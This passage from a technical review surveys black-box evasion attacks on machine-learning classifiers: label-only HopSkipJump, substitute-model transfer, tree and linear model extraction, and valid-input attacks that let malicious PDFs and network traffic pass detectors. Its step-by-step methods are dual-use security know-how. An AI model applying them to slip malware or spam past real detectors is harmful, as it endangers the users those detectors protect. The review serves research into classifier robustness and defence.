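The attacker may then settle on the wrong piece of the boundary. Suppose a tree assigns class 1 when $x_1$ is above 1 or $x_2$ is above 0.3, and the attacker starts at $(0, 0)$ and searches in the direction $(1, 0)$. The distance to the boundary is 1, and any small tilt makes it longer. As the direction tilts towards $x_2$, the distance rises to 1.04 at $(1, 0.3)$, then falls towards 0.3 for a change to $x_2$ alone. An attacker who takes only small steps that shorten the distance therefore stops at 1, with a perturbation more than three times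 as large as necessary. The attacker can start again from a different direction, but this requires a new set of queries.

### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, found a cheaper way to use labels. The method of Cheng and colleagues needs several queries to measure the distance after each tilt, while HopSkipJump uses one query for each random direction. It works from a point on the boundary, where even a tiny change can alter the label:

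1. Start from a misclassified input, for example the original image with enough random noise added.
2. Move it towards the original by repeated halving, stopping just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
3. Submit $B$ inputs around this point, each a short distance $\delta$ away in a random direction $u_b$. Record $\phi = +1$ if the input is misclassified and $\phi = -1$ if it isn't.
4. Estimate the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region as

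$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x + \delta u_b)\,u_b$$

5. Take a step in that direction, halving its length until the result is misclassified, then return to step 2.

The sum adds the directions that lead to a misclassified input and subtracts those that don't. In the spam example, the point with 2.5 links and 2 known names is on the boundary. Removing links or adding names gets the message through, while adding links or removing names doesn't. Averaging the four directions this way gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which has the correct signs but weights both features equally. With many random directions, the average approaches the correct ratio of two to one.

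Choosing $\delta$ involves a trade-off like the one for $h$. The boundary may curve within that distance and distort the estimate if $\delta$ is too large, but if it is too small, nearly all the samples fall on the same side, because repeated halving never lands exactly on the boundary. Chen and colleagues set $\delta$ to the current distance from the original divided by the number of features. They also subtract the average label from each $\phi$, which reduces the noise when one side has more samples than the other.

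The table shows the median $L_2$ perturbation in their untargeted attacks on ResNet networks.

| Data | Queries | Random walk | Boundary distance (Cheng) | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |

Even so, attacks that use only labels need many more queries than attacks that use scores. When HopSkipJump minimized the largest change to any pixel, the median change on ImageNet was still 0.057 after 1,000 queries. The Square attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 74 queries to fool the same type of network with a limit of 0.05. The gap is more than tenfold, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different images.

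Withholding scores helps more against an attacker who wants one particular wrong class. On ImageNet, targeted attacks still had a median perturbation of 10.95 after 20,000 queries, compared with about 0.96 for white-box targeted attacks. This was 13 times the untargeted figure. On CIFAR-10, however, targeted HopSkipJump came close to white-box results with 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

The convergence proof for HopSkipJump assumes that the hidden score is smooth and has a nonzero slope at the boundary. A forest's score has neither property, but HopSkipJump's gradient estimate can still work. Where the boundary is at $x_1 = 0.5$, each sample's label depends only on which side of 0.5 it falls, so averaging the samples' directions, signed by label, gives a direction along $x_1$. This is probably why HopSkipJump did much more damage than ZOO to XGBoost on the phishing data, even though Rajhans and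 Khawarey gave it only eight iterations of 20 samples. HopSkipJump also needs a misclassified starting point, which can be harder to get, as it was for most of Islam and Shihavuddin's power-grid records.

### What hiding the trees is worth

*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* runs several attacks on the same boosted trees and compares their perturbations with the exact minimum. This lets us estimate how much an attacker loses by not seeing the trees. The table below gives perturbations as average $L_\infty$ distances, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

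The white-box attack is the paper's own search over lists of leaves. The score-based attack, Cube, is a random search similar to Square Attack. The label-only column gives the better result from HopSkipJump and SignOPT. SignOPT is a successor to the attack of Cheng and colleagues.

| Data | Features | Exact minimum | White-box | Scores | Labels only | Labels only ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
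| Diabetes | 8 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 1.4 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 1.2 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.047 | 1.7 |
| Web spam | 254 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 16 |
| Clothing images | 784 | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 8.4 |

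With 54 features or fewer, hiding both the trees and the scores made the perturbation at most 2.3 times as large as the minimum. With hundreds of features, the factor was between 5 and 16. This may partly be because more features give an attacker more directions to explore with each batch of queries. Models with hundreds of features also tend to have more trees, which could make the boundary more rugged and the search more likely to get stuck.

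Returning only the label may give little protection even when it forces an attacker to make a much larger change. For web spam, a label-only attacker needed a change 16 times the minimum, but that was only 1.3% of each feature's range. Whether this protects the owner depends on how much an attacker can change a page without spoiling it.

For $L_2$ distance on MNIST, the better label-only attack needed 1.20, which is 28 times the minimum of 0.043. Cheng and colleagues attacked a different boosted-tree model, so their figure of 0.551 isn't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that their attack levelled off because it was stuck well above the minimum.

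These factors probably overstate the protection, because the label-only attacks had one starting point per input while the white-box and score-based attacks had 20, and *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* finds that more starting points can produce smaller perturbations. The paper also measures running time without fixing a common number of queries, so a patient attacker might do better than the table indicates.

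On MNIST, training the trees to resist attack protected them more than hiding them did. It raised the exact minimum from 0.014 to 0.270, a factor of about 19. The better label-only attack needed 0.389 against the hardened model, only 1.4 times the new minimum. If the model leaks, an owner who hardened the trees keeps most of this protection, but one who only hid them loses it.

### Evidence on random forests

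The same paper doesn't report label-only attacks on random forests. It does report results for Cube, which needed $L_2$ perturbations between 1.6 and 3.2 times the exact minimum. Some of that gap exists because Cube isn't designed to minimize $L_2$ distance, not because the trees are hidden.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how to evade tree ensembles using only the classifier's decisions. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection* (2024) cites their work and that of Kantchelian and colleagues as evidence that tree ensembles can be easier to evade than a single SVM or an ensemble of SVMs. This undermines the idea that a forest is safer because an attacker has to fool many trees at once.

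But the experiment was narrower than that conclusion. According to *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, every feature and every tree's output had two possible values. An attacker doesn't have to choose a step length when features have only two values. The attack gave each feature a weight and tried to change as few features as possible. In the black-box version, the attacker also trained substitute models, so the results don't show how well an attacker can do by measuring the hidden forest directly.

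*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates for a label-only attack on tabular data. The attack changes influential features until the label flips, finds the boundary by binary search, and then moves features back towards their original values while the input remains misclassified. With at most 10 iterations, it succeeded against random forests on 95.9% of inputs for credit card approval, 96.9% for forest cover, and 100% for three smaller data sets.

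These figures are weak evidence of how much withholding scores helps. The attack ranks features by SHAP values, which Kazoom and colleagues calculate from the model's output. Someone who sees only labels would have to estimate that ranking with extra queries or obtain it from another model. The paper also reports iterations instead of queries, and its results tables don't give the size of the perturbations.

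Without those sizes, a success rate of 100% may not mean that the forest made a mistake. One of the three smaller data sets describes finished games of tic-tac-toe, and changing a single square can change who won. Another gives the weights on a balance and their distances from the centre, which together determine which way it tips. If the attack changes those numbers enough, the new label may be correct.

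## Can an attacker avoid most queries by building a copy?

An attacker who wants to alter many inputs can avoid most queries by training a substitute model on one batch of labels from the hidden classifier. The attacker can then compute the substitute's gradient without further queries, use it to make adversarial examples, and submit only the finished ones. This can work with a few hundred labels against linear models and some neural networks. It is less reliable against random forests, which a smooth substitute may approximate poorly.

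### Right direction, wrong distance

A substitute can be useful without matching the hidden model closely. Suppose the spam filter $g(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 - 3$ is hidden and the attacker has trained this substitute:

$$\hat g(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 - 7$$

The substitute and the hidden filter both give the message with 4 links and 2 known names a score of 3. Their weights differ in size but have the same signs, so the attacker correctly removes links and adds names. Changing each count by 0.8 lowers the substitute's score to −0.2, but the hidden filter's score is 0.6, so it still labels the message as spam. Changing each count by 1.1 gets the message past both. An attacker who relies on transfer should therefore go well past the substitute's boundary, which requires a larger perturbation.

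It is less clear why models with very different structures share these directions. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites one proposed explanation, that the weakness lies in the data, so models trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns. But *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the causes as poorly understood and notes that transfer does not always happen. Forcing one particular wrong class is also harder with a substitute, because the hidden model may make a different mistake. This problem does not arise with only two classes, as in most spam and malware detection, because a misclassified input can only go to the other class.

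### Choosing which inputs to label

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, gave a procedure for training a substitute with label-only access:

1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a type of substitute that suits the task.
3. Ask the hidden classifier to label every new input in the set.
4. Train the substitute on the labels.
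5. Make a new input from each existing one by moving every feature a distance $\lambda$ according to the sign of the substitute's gradient:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla \hat g_c(x)\big)$$

where $c$ is the class that the hidden classifier chose for $x$, and $\hat g_c$ is the substitute's score for that class.

6. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

The set doubles each round, so 100 inputs become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The gradient directs the queries to where the substitute's output changes fastest, which should help the substitute learn the boundary. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, the substitute learned nothing useful, probably because noise doesn't resemble real inputs.

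Taken literally, though, a positive $\lambda$ moves inputs away from the substitute's boundary, because it raises the score of the class they already have. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the spam message with 4 links and 2 known names produces one with 4.5 and 1.5, which is more obviously spam. A negative $\lambda$ produces one with 3.5 and 2.5, nearer the boundary. Switching the sign of $\lambda$ every three rounds raised a substitute's agreement with the neural network it copied from 78.0% to 89.3% of test digits. Papernot and colleagues suggest this helped because repeated steps in one direction push inputs outside their valid range. Getting labels on both sides of each input may have helped too.

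The attacker can also stop the number of queries from doubling each round by extending only 400 randomly chosen inputs per round after the third. Ten rounds then take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Agreement in the same test was 82.9%, still higher than with the original procedure.

### Tests on hosted models

Papernot and colleagues tried the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on customers' data. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits, and the service trained a network with 94.97% accuracy whose design and parameters they could not see. They then trained two substitutes and let each pixel change by up to 0.3, the same generous limit Bhagoji and colleagues used on these digits.

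| Starting set | Labelled inputs after six rounds | Substitute's accuracy | Examples that MetaMind misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | 6,400 | 67.0% | 78.72% |
| 150 digits from the MNIST test set | 9,600 | 81.2% | 84.24% |

The paper gives only the 6,400 figure, which it calculates from 100 starting digits. The 9,600 figure comes from applying the same doubling to 150 starting digits, so the better-known result of 84.24% probably took more labels than the paper suggests.

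The first substitute got a third of ordinary digits wrong, yet its examples fooled MetaMind nearly four times in five. In a test on traffic signs, examples from the least accurate of three substitutes transferred about as well as those from the others, or better. The substitute's design mattered more than its accuracy. In a local test on digits with a limit of 0.4, success ranged from 43% to 76% across nine designs, and the best design was the same as the target's. That is a considerable spread for an attacker who has to guess the design, though Papernot and colleagues call the impact limited.

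They also attacked digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services, again using only labels. The table shows how often each service misclassified the altered digits.

| Service | Queries | Neural network as substitute | Logistic regression as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% |
| Amazon | 2,000 | 95.68% | 95.83% |
| Amazon | 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% |
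| Google | 800 | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| Google | 2,000 | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| Google | 6,400 | 97.17% | 92.05% |

The rows with 2,000 queries use both the alternating sign and the cap on new inputs. Amazon's documentation later revealed that its model was a logistic regression, which helps explain why a logistic regression substitute did so well after only 800 queries. Google did not disclose its model type. Both services misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits, so the table slightly overstates the attack's effect.

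The attacker used the same 800 labels to attack 10,000 digits, which is less than one query for every ten digits. The grouped finite-difference attack of Bhagoji and colleagues used 8,000 queries for a single digit, though it succeeded 98.4% of the time. Although the networks differ, it is fairly clear that an attacker sending thousands of spam messages, who can accept some failures, should build a substitute. If one particular input has to get through, the attacker may have to query the target directly.

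Adversarial examples made on a substitute can even work better than those made with the target's own gradient. Papernot and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15, then attacked it with changes of up to 0.4. Examples made with the network's own gradient succeeded 43.3% of the time, and those made on a substitute succeeded 71.3% of the time. When the network was trained with changes of up to 0.3 instead, its own gradient gave 29.6% and the substitute 10.3%. The weaker training apparently made the gradient misleading without removing the adversarial examples, while the stronger training removed many of them.

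### Transfer between types of model

In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained five types of classifier on MNIST to see how much the type of model matters. They made adversarial examples for each classifier and tested them on the others. Examples made for logistic regression fooled an SVM 91.43% of the time and a decision tree 87.42% of the time. Overall, the tree was the most vulnerable, with error rates of 47.2% to 89.3% depending on the source of the examples, and the neural network was the most resistant, with rates of 0.8% to 38.3%. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the class of the most similar training example, was also fairly resistant.

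The SVM result is less surprising given that the SVM was linear, as is the boundary between any two classes in logistic regression. The experiment does not show how well examples transfer to an SVM with a radial kernel. Examples made for the tree had much smaller perturbations, averaging 1.05% by $L_1$ distance compared with 11.5% for the rest, which may explain some of the lowest transfer rates.

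The tree was easy to fool but hard to copy. When the attacker had only labels and 100 starting digits, the substitutes agreed with the hidden models on these shares of test digits:

| Substitute | Agreement with the SVM | Agreement with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 77–84% | 49–63% |
| Logistic regression | 72–82% | 34–42% |

These figures measure agreement, not the success of an attack. The logistic regression whose examples fooled the tree 87.42% of the time was trained on all 50,000 training digits. An attacker with plenty of similar data can therefore expect good results against a single tree, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would do with only 100 digits and the tree's labels.

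*Transferability in Machine Learning* did not test a forest. The closest model it tested was a committee of the five different models, which chose the class with the most votes. Examples made for logistic regression fooled the committee 44.14% of the time, about half as often as they fooled the tree or the SVM alone.

### Copying the model exactly

In model extraction, an attacker builds a model that gives the same answers as the original. For a linear model with two classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed only one query per unknown parameter. With more classes, each class has its own weights and constant, but the method is similar. They extracted a digit classifier with 64 features and 10 classes from Amazon in $10 \times 65 = 650$ queries, for seven cents.

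A decision tree doesn't give equations to solve, so the attack used the tree's output to recognize which leaf an input had reached. In the four-leaf tree from the earlier example of symbolic prediction, a message with 3 links or fewer gets −1 if it has up to 5 known names and −2 if it has more. A message with more than 3 links gets 2 if it has up to 1 known name and 0.5 if it has more.

A message with 4 links and 2 known names gets 0.5. With no links it gets −1, so there must be a threshold between 0 and 4 links, and repeated halving locates it at 3. With 4 links but no known names, the message gets 2, and halving locates the second threshold at 1 known name. The attacker then goes back to the message with no links and 2 known names. Raising the known names to 10 changes the output from −1 to −2, and halving locates the last threshold at 5, which gives the attacker the whole tree.

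The search can miss a threshold if the leaves on both sides give the same output. Tramèr and colleagues avoided much of this problem on BigML, a service that hosts decision trees, because it accepted inputs with missing features. When an input reached a split on a missing feature, BigML returned the output stored at that point, so the attacker could explore the tree from the top down. The table gives results for four public trees, with agreement measured on test data.

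| Tree | Leaves | Distinct outputs | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement | Queries, incomplete inputs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100% | 1,150 | 100% |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.5% | 4,013 | 100% |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 42,324 | 87.2% | 21,808 | 99.7% |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 101,057 | 100% | 29,609 | 100% |

Extracting a large tree only makes sense if the attacker has many inputs to change or wants the model itself. Extraction gives the attacker white-box access, which lets them use the exact methods for finding the smallest change.

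Without scores, the attacker can train a rough copy, query the inputs about which the copy is least certain, and retrain. On data sets with 2 to 112 features, this method copied linear models with over 99% agreement after an average of 827 queries. SVMs with a radial kernel took about 2,050. These are few queries, and the attacker can then compute the copy's slopes to full precision, unaffected by the service's rounding.

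Tramèr and colleagues suspected that forests would be harder to extract, but didn't test any. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) points out that any forest can be rewritten as a single decision tree, so in principle an attacker can extract it in the same way. The forest with thresholds at 0.42, 0.50 and 0.61 becomes a tree with four leaves. But if ten trees have four leaves each and all use different features, the combined tree can need $4^{10}$ leaves, or about a million, so an attacker can usually only approximate a real forest.

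### How well do attacks transfer to forests?

The best-known evidence in favour of forests comes from Maiorca, Biggio and colleagues' *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017). They trained detectors on 50 features that count elements and system calls in Flash files, with each count capped at 10. The attacker could add content but not remove it, to avoid breaking the malware. At a 5% false-alarm rate, every malicious file evaded the SVMs after 100 additions, while the forest still caught 40%.

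The comparison was unequal because the attacker had full knowledge of the SVMs and used their gradients, but attacked the forest with examples made for a radial SVM trained on the same files. Maiorca and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that forests are generally safer. The radial SVM may have been a poor imitation of the forest, and they expect that a white-box attack such as that of Kantchelian and colleagues might do better. Even so, 60% of the malware evaded the forest without any queries to it.

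Newer measurements also show imperfect transfer. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) reports that malware examples made on a neural network with a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.010$ fooled a random forest 18.9% of the time with a single-step attack and 16.0% with repeated steps. Repeated steps fit the perturbation more closely to the substitute's boundary, which can make the example worse at fooling other models. The paper describes transfer to forests as effective at moderate limits, which are larger than this one.

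Attackers also can't easily predict which substitute's examples will transfer best. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* compared substitutes for attacking language models that classify network traffic. Examples from logistic regression succeeded 50.5% of the time and those from boosted trees 50.1%, so the simpler substitute did as well, although none of the targets was a forest. For image networks, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds that a substitute's own robustness does not predict how well its examples transfer.

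Some researchers test a forest's robustness by transfer. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), for example, attacks its forest with examples made on a neural network, because the forest has no gradient. This realistically tests one kind of attacker, but it can make a forest look safer than it is. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) instead attacked forests directly, with a method that doesn't depend on gradients alone. The forests' accuracy fell from 95.9% to 48.3% on a set of web addresses and from 64.6% to 27.5% on a second data set.

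Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, tested an attacker who knows only the features and their ranges and has 1,000 label-only queries. In their reverse-engineering attack, the attacker repeatedly picks one accepted and one rejected input and queries a point near the middle, shifted a little to the side, which concentrates the queries around the boundary. The attacker then trains a linear SVM on the answers as a substitute for the classifier and uses it to check new attack inputs. In a simpler attack, anchor points, the attacker trains no substitute, but looks for accepted inputs near known legitimate ones, then mixes and varies the inputs found.

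The table shows the share of attack inputs that each hidden model accepted as legitimate, averaged over ten data sets.

| Hidden model | Linear substitute | Anchor points |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 91.2% | 97.7% |
| SVM with a radial kernel | 85.5% | 93.0% |
| Random forest of 50 trees | 72.6% | 89.5% |
| Single decision tree | 62.2% | 82.8% |

These rates overstate the danger, because the attack inputs did not have to stay close to any malicious original. An input made by varying legitimate email may be accepted because it is harmless, and a spammer gains nothing by sending it. The comparison between models is more informative. The linear substitute worked less well on forests and trees than on SVMs, as expected if it is a poor imitation of forests and trees.

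The acceptance rates behind these averages also varied widely between data sets. On a set of network intrusions, the forest accepted only 27% of the inputs from the linear substitute, and the single tree accepted 54%. On email, the forest accepted 98% and the single tree 11%.

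## Do these attacks work on deployed systems, where inputs must remain valid?

Researchers have fooled realistic malware detectors and a commercial image classifier with inputs that remained valid, but ordinary finite differences are often unsuitable for finding such inputs. In most of the experiments so far, the attacker could set the features to any values. On a deployed system, the attacker submits a file, a message or network traffic, and the owner's software computes the features from it. Many combinations of feature values correspond to no possible input, and others correspond to malware that no longer runs.

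### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard terms. The problem space contains the real objects, such as files or network connections. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that the classifier takes as input. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features, $x = \varphi(z)$.

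To compute a finite difference, the attacker needs the score at $x + he_i$, and so must find an object with exactly those features. This is easy for an image, because the pixels are the features. For software, there may be no such object, and the attacker may not know the feature map $\varphi$.

Suppose a detector describes a network connection by its number of packets, its total bytes and its mean packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 6,000 bytes has a mean of 600. An attacker can't raise the number of packets to 11 and leave the other two features unchanged, because 11 packets with a mean of 600 bytes would total 6,600 bytes, not 6,000. The attacker can send an extra packet containing only 40 bytes of headers instead, which raises the total to 6,040 bytes and lowers the mean to about 549.

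This can reverse the direction of the attack. Let the detector's score be

$$g = 0.2 \times \text{packets} + 0.01 \times \text{mean size} - 5$$

The original connection scores 3. The slope for packets is 0.2, which suggests that removing packets would lower the score. Yet adding the small packet lowers it to 2.69, because this also changes other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call features that change as a by-product "side-effect features". An attacker can still use finite differences by measuring the effect of whole edits, such as adding a small packet, instead of single features.

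They list four things that anyone designing such an attack has to specify:

- which edits are available (a sender can pad a packet but can't rewrite the server's replies)
- what the object must still do afterwards
- whether it would look plausible to a person who inspected it
- whether the edits survive preprocessing, such as a program that strips out unused code.

The size of the perturbation matters less for malware than for images, because a malware author doesn't care how many features change as long as the program works. Using about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues showed that they could produce, in a few minutes per app, working malware that evaded both a well-known detector and a version of it hardened against evasion.

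### What happens to success rates when inputs must be valid?

Many studies of attacks on tabular data don't address whether the altered inputs remain valid. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, cites one study in which up to 99% of the generated samples broke the constraints that valid inputs must meet. It also notes that meeting these constraints shrinks the space an attacker can search, which may weaken the attack.

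*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on boosted trees that classify network connections as benign or as one of several kinds of attack. The model used four features: the bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol and the state of the connection. The last two are categorical, and the model receives each as a row of zeros with a single 1. In the table, an input is "valid" if its byte count is a whole number and each categorical feature has exactly one 1.

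| Attack | Class changed, any values | Class changed, valid | Passed as benign, any values | Passed as benign, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 100% | 48.3% |
| Boundary Attack (a random walk) | 68.8% | 9.4% | 100% | 12.2% |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A2PM | – | 89.2% | – | 84.5% |

Without the validity rules, HopSkipJump set features that can only be 0 or 1 to values as high as 247,739, so its 100% success rate is not evidence that it would work on real traffic. With the rules, it still got almost half of the malicious connections past the model.

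The drop from 100% to 48.3% overstates how much the validity requirement protects a classifier's owner. The constrained versions of two image attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack, repaired the result only at the end, which sometimes undid the attack. A2PM, an attack designed for tables that uses the distribution of real data, did far better and took 0.17 seconds for all 1,000 samples, compared with 196 seconds for HopSkipJump.

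ZOO, the only finite-difference attack in the test, found no adversarial examples. Silva and colleagues ran it with default settings, so the difference step may again have been too small to reach a threshold.

Validity is also a weak requirement here. Changing the protocol can satisfy the encoding but stop the intrusion from working, and the state of a connection depends partly on how the other machine responds. Silva and colleagues suggest adding dependencies between features.

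Other attacks build such dependencies into the search. One method in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* turns each rule into a penalty and adds it to the loss. For the rule that bytes equal packets times mean size, the penalty could be

$$|\text{bytes} - \text{packets} \times \text{mean size}|$$

which is zero for a consistent connection. The attacker can compute this without a query, so the same penalty would fit into a finite-difference attack. The paper combines this method with a search that doesn't need gradients. This was the kind of attack that roughly halved the accuracy of forests on web addresses, so the forests were vulnerable even to attacks that took the rules into account.

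If the rules for valid inputs aren't written down, an attacker can try to learn them from example records. *CaFA* (2025) extracts rules such as which values never occur together, then moves each adversarial example to a nearby point that obeys them. Against neural networks on three data sets, it produced valid adversarial examples more often than earlier attacks, and with smaller changes to the inputs. Rules learned this way can be too strict or too loose. For example, they may forbid a valid combination that is missing from the records by chance.

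Validity constraints sometimes leave an attacker with almost no options, as the exact analysis of the forest trained on CIC-IDS2017 showed. How much they help the classifier's owner seems to depend on whether the attacker controls the features that determine the class.

### Evading two PDF detectors with scores

The best-known tests on real files used two detectors of malicious PDFs, PDFrate and Hidost. PDFrate is a random forest of 1,000 trees, and its score is the share of trees that classify a file as malicious. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* describes PDFrate as a live online service that returned a probability for any file submitted to it. Hidost is an SVM with a radial kernel and 6,087 features, each recording whether a certain element is present in the file's structure.

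Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, attacked local versions of both detectors because they didn't want to flood online services with malware. Their attacker sees the detector's score and knows roughly what kind of features it uses, but not the features themselves. The search makes random edits to a malicious file, borrowing material from harmless ones. It then runs each variant in a sandbox, an isolated machine that shows whether the file still carries out its attack. Variants that still work and have lower scores go on to the next round. Each run tested 48 variants per round for at most 20 rounds, up to about 960 in total.

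The search found working, evasive versions of all 500 files for both detectors. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost, with most of that time spent in the sandbox. Later files took less time because the search reused sequences of edits that had worked before.

Xu and colleagues evaded Hidost even though its designers had built it to resist evasion. The designers had reported that their strongest attack raised the number of missed files from 28 to only 30 out of 5,000. That attack could only add content, whereas Xu and colleagues could also delete and replace it. However, 761 of the 2,859 evasive files they produced relied only on additions, so the earlier test was too weak even for attacks that only add content.

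The 500 files were selected from an archive of 10,980. Most of the others were excluded because the sandbox didn't reproduce their behaviour, which has little to do with how easy they are to disguise. Even before the attack, Hidost was weak on this collection, flagging only 502 of the 1,384 files that worked in the sandbox.

Xu and colleagues also tested each evasive file on the other detector. Versions made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use can therefore succeed often or almost never, depending on which one they practised on.

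### Evading them with accept-or-reject answers

Xu and colleagues thought hiding the scores might make their attack infeasible. Dang, Huang and Chang tested this on the same 500 files in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017). Their attacker has a tool that makes random edits, a sandbox, and a detector that returns only accept or reject.

They built a score from these answers. If an attacker applies a long series of random edits to a malicious file, the file eventually stops working and the detector eventually accepts it. If acceptance comes first, the files between the two points are evasive. Otherwise, the number of edits between the two points measures how close the attempt came. In one of their examples, with Hidost as the detector, a file typically broke after 42 edits and was accepted after 60, a gap of 18. A file with a gap of 10 would be a better place to continue from.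 The attacker can find both points by repeatedly halving the series, without testing after every edit. The method is similar to the boundary-distance attack of Cheng and colleagues, but it counts edits instead of measuring straight-line distance.

This attack also evaded both detectors with all 500 files. It needed at most 494 queries to PDFrate for most files and up to 786 for the hardest. It needed as few as 427 queries to Hidost. A simpler search, which tried random series of edits until one worked, took about 1,500 queries to PDFrate for most files.

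Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter by lowering the score at which they reject a file, which is normally 0.5 for PDFrate and 0 for Hidost. They also capped each attack at 2,500 queries.

| Detector and threshold | Random series of edits | Search with scores (Xu) | Accept-or-reject only (Dang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFrate, 0.45 | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| PDFrate, 0.35 | 5% | 26% | 35% |
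| Hidost, −0.75 | 8% | 50% | 62% |

The attack without scores did at least as well as the one with them. Dang and colleagues suggest that their attack, the one without scores, makes better use of the sandbox because it measures how close a file is to breaking, while the search by Xu and colleagues only checks whether it has broken. They also switched off that search's reuse of successful edits, to compare the two methods on single files. Withholding scores clearly didn't protect these detectors, but given these other differences, the table doesn't show that scores are useless to an attacker.

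The stricter threshold helped much more. It may also do little harm, since PDFrate's designers reported that moving the threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 hardly affected accuracy on ordinary files.

Neither group could have used ordinary finite differences. An attacker who edits a file can't set one feature at a time. In one case, adding harmless content changed 25 of PDFrate's features at once and lowered the file's score from 0.998 to 0.43. Hidost's features are all 0 or 1, so they can't be changed by a small amount. Even if an attacker could switch each one separately, one full gradient would take 6,088 queries, over six times as many as a full run of Xu and colleagues' search. Many edits also break the file, which makes a low score useless. Dang and colleagues also had no scores to subtract.

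### Google Cloud Vision

Most of these problems don't arise with images, since almost any small change to a photograph gives another valid photograph. Commercial services are still difficult to attack because they return so little information. In 2017, Google Cloud Vision, which labels the contents of pictures, returned up to ten labels per picture, with scores that weren't probabilities, and Google had published no full list of the possible labels. (This is a different service from the one on which Papernot and colleagues trained and attacked their own models.)

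Suppose an attacker wants the service to label a photograph of two skiers as a dog. "Dog" isn't among the labels it returns for the skiers, so there is no score for "dog" from which to measure a difference. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by working backwards:

1. Start with a photograph of a dog.
2. Move every pixel towards the photograph of the skiers, but only as far as "dog" stays on the list.
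3. Raise the score for "dog", using finite differences along random directions.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the picture is within the allowed distance of the skiers.

The final picture looked like the skiers, with no colour value changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. labsix's announcement, *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), describes the attack as the first targeted one on a commercial classifier that returns only some of its scores.

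The same group measured how much harder it is to attack Inception-v3 when the attacker lacks information. Each attack could change each colour value by at most 0.05 and had a randomly chosen target class.

| What the attacker sees | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| The top class and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million |

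In the last row, the attacker replaces the score with a count of how often the classifier still returns the target class for 50 slightly noisy copies of each picture. The attack needed about four times as many queries when all but the top score was hidden, and over 200 times as many when that score was hidden too. Later label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump use queries more efficiently, so the last figure reflects the methods of 2018 more than the limits of label-only attacks in general.

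Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, estimated that the skier picture had taken about 20,000 queries. They repeated the task with about 500. Their attack also starts from a picture of the target class, but it takes its gradients from about ten public image networks and queries the service only to check the results. At 2019 prices, this reduced the cost from about $26 to $0.60.

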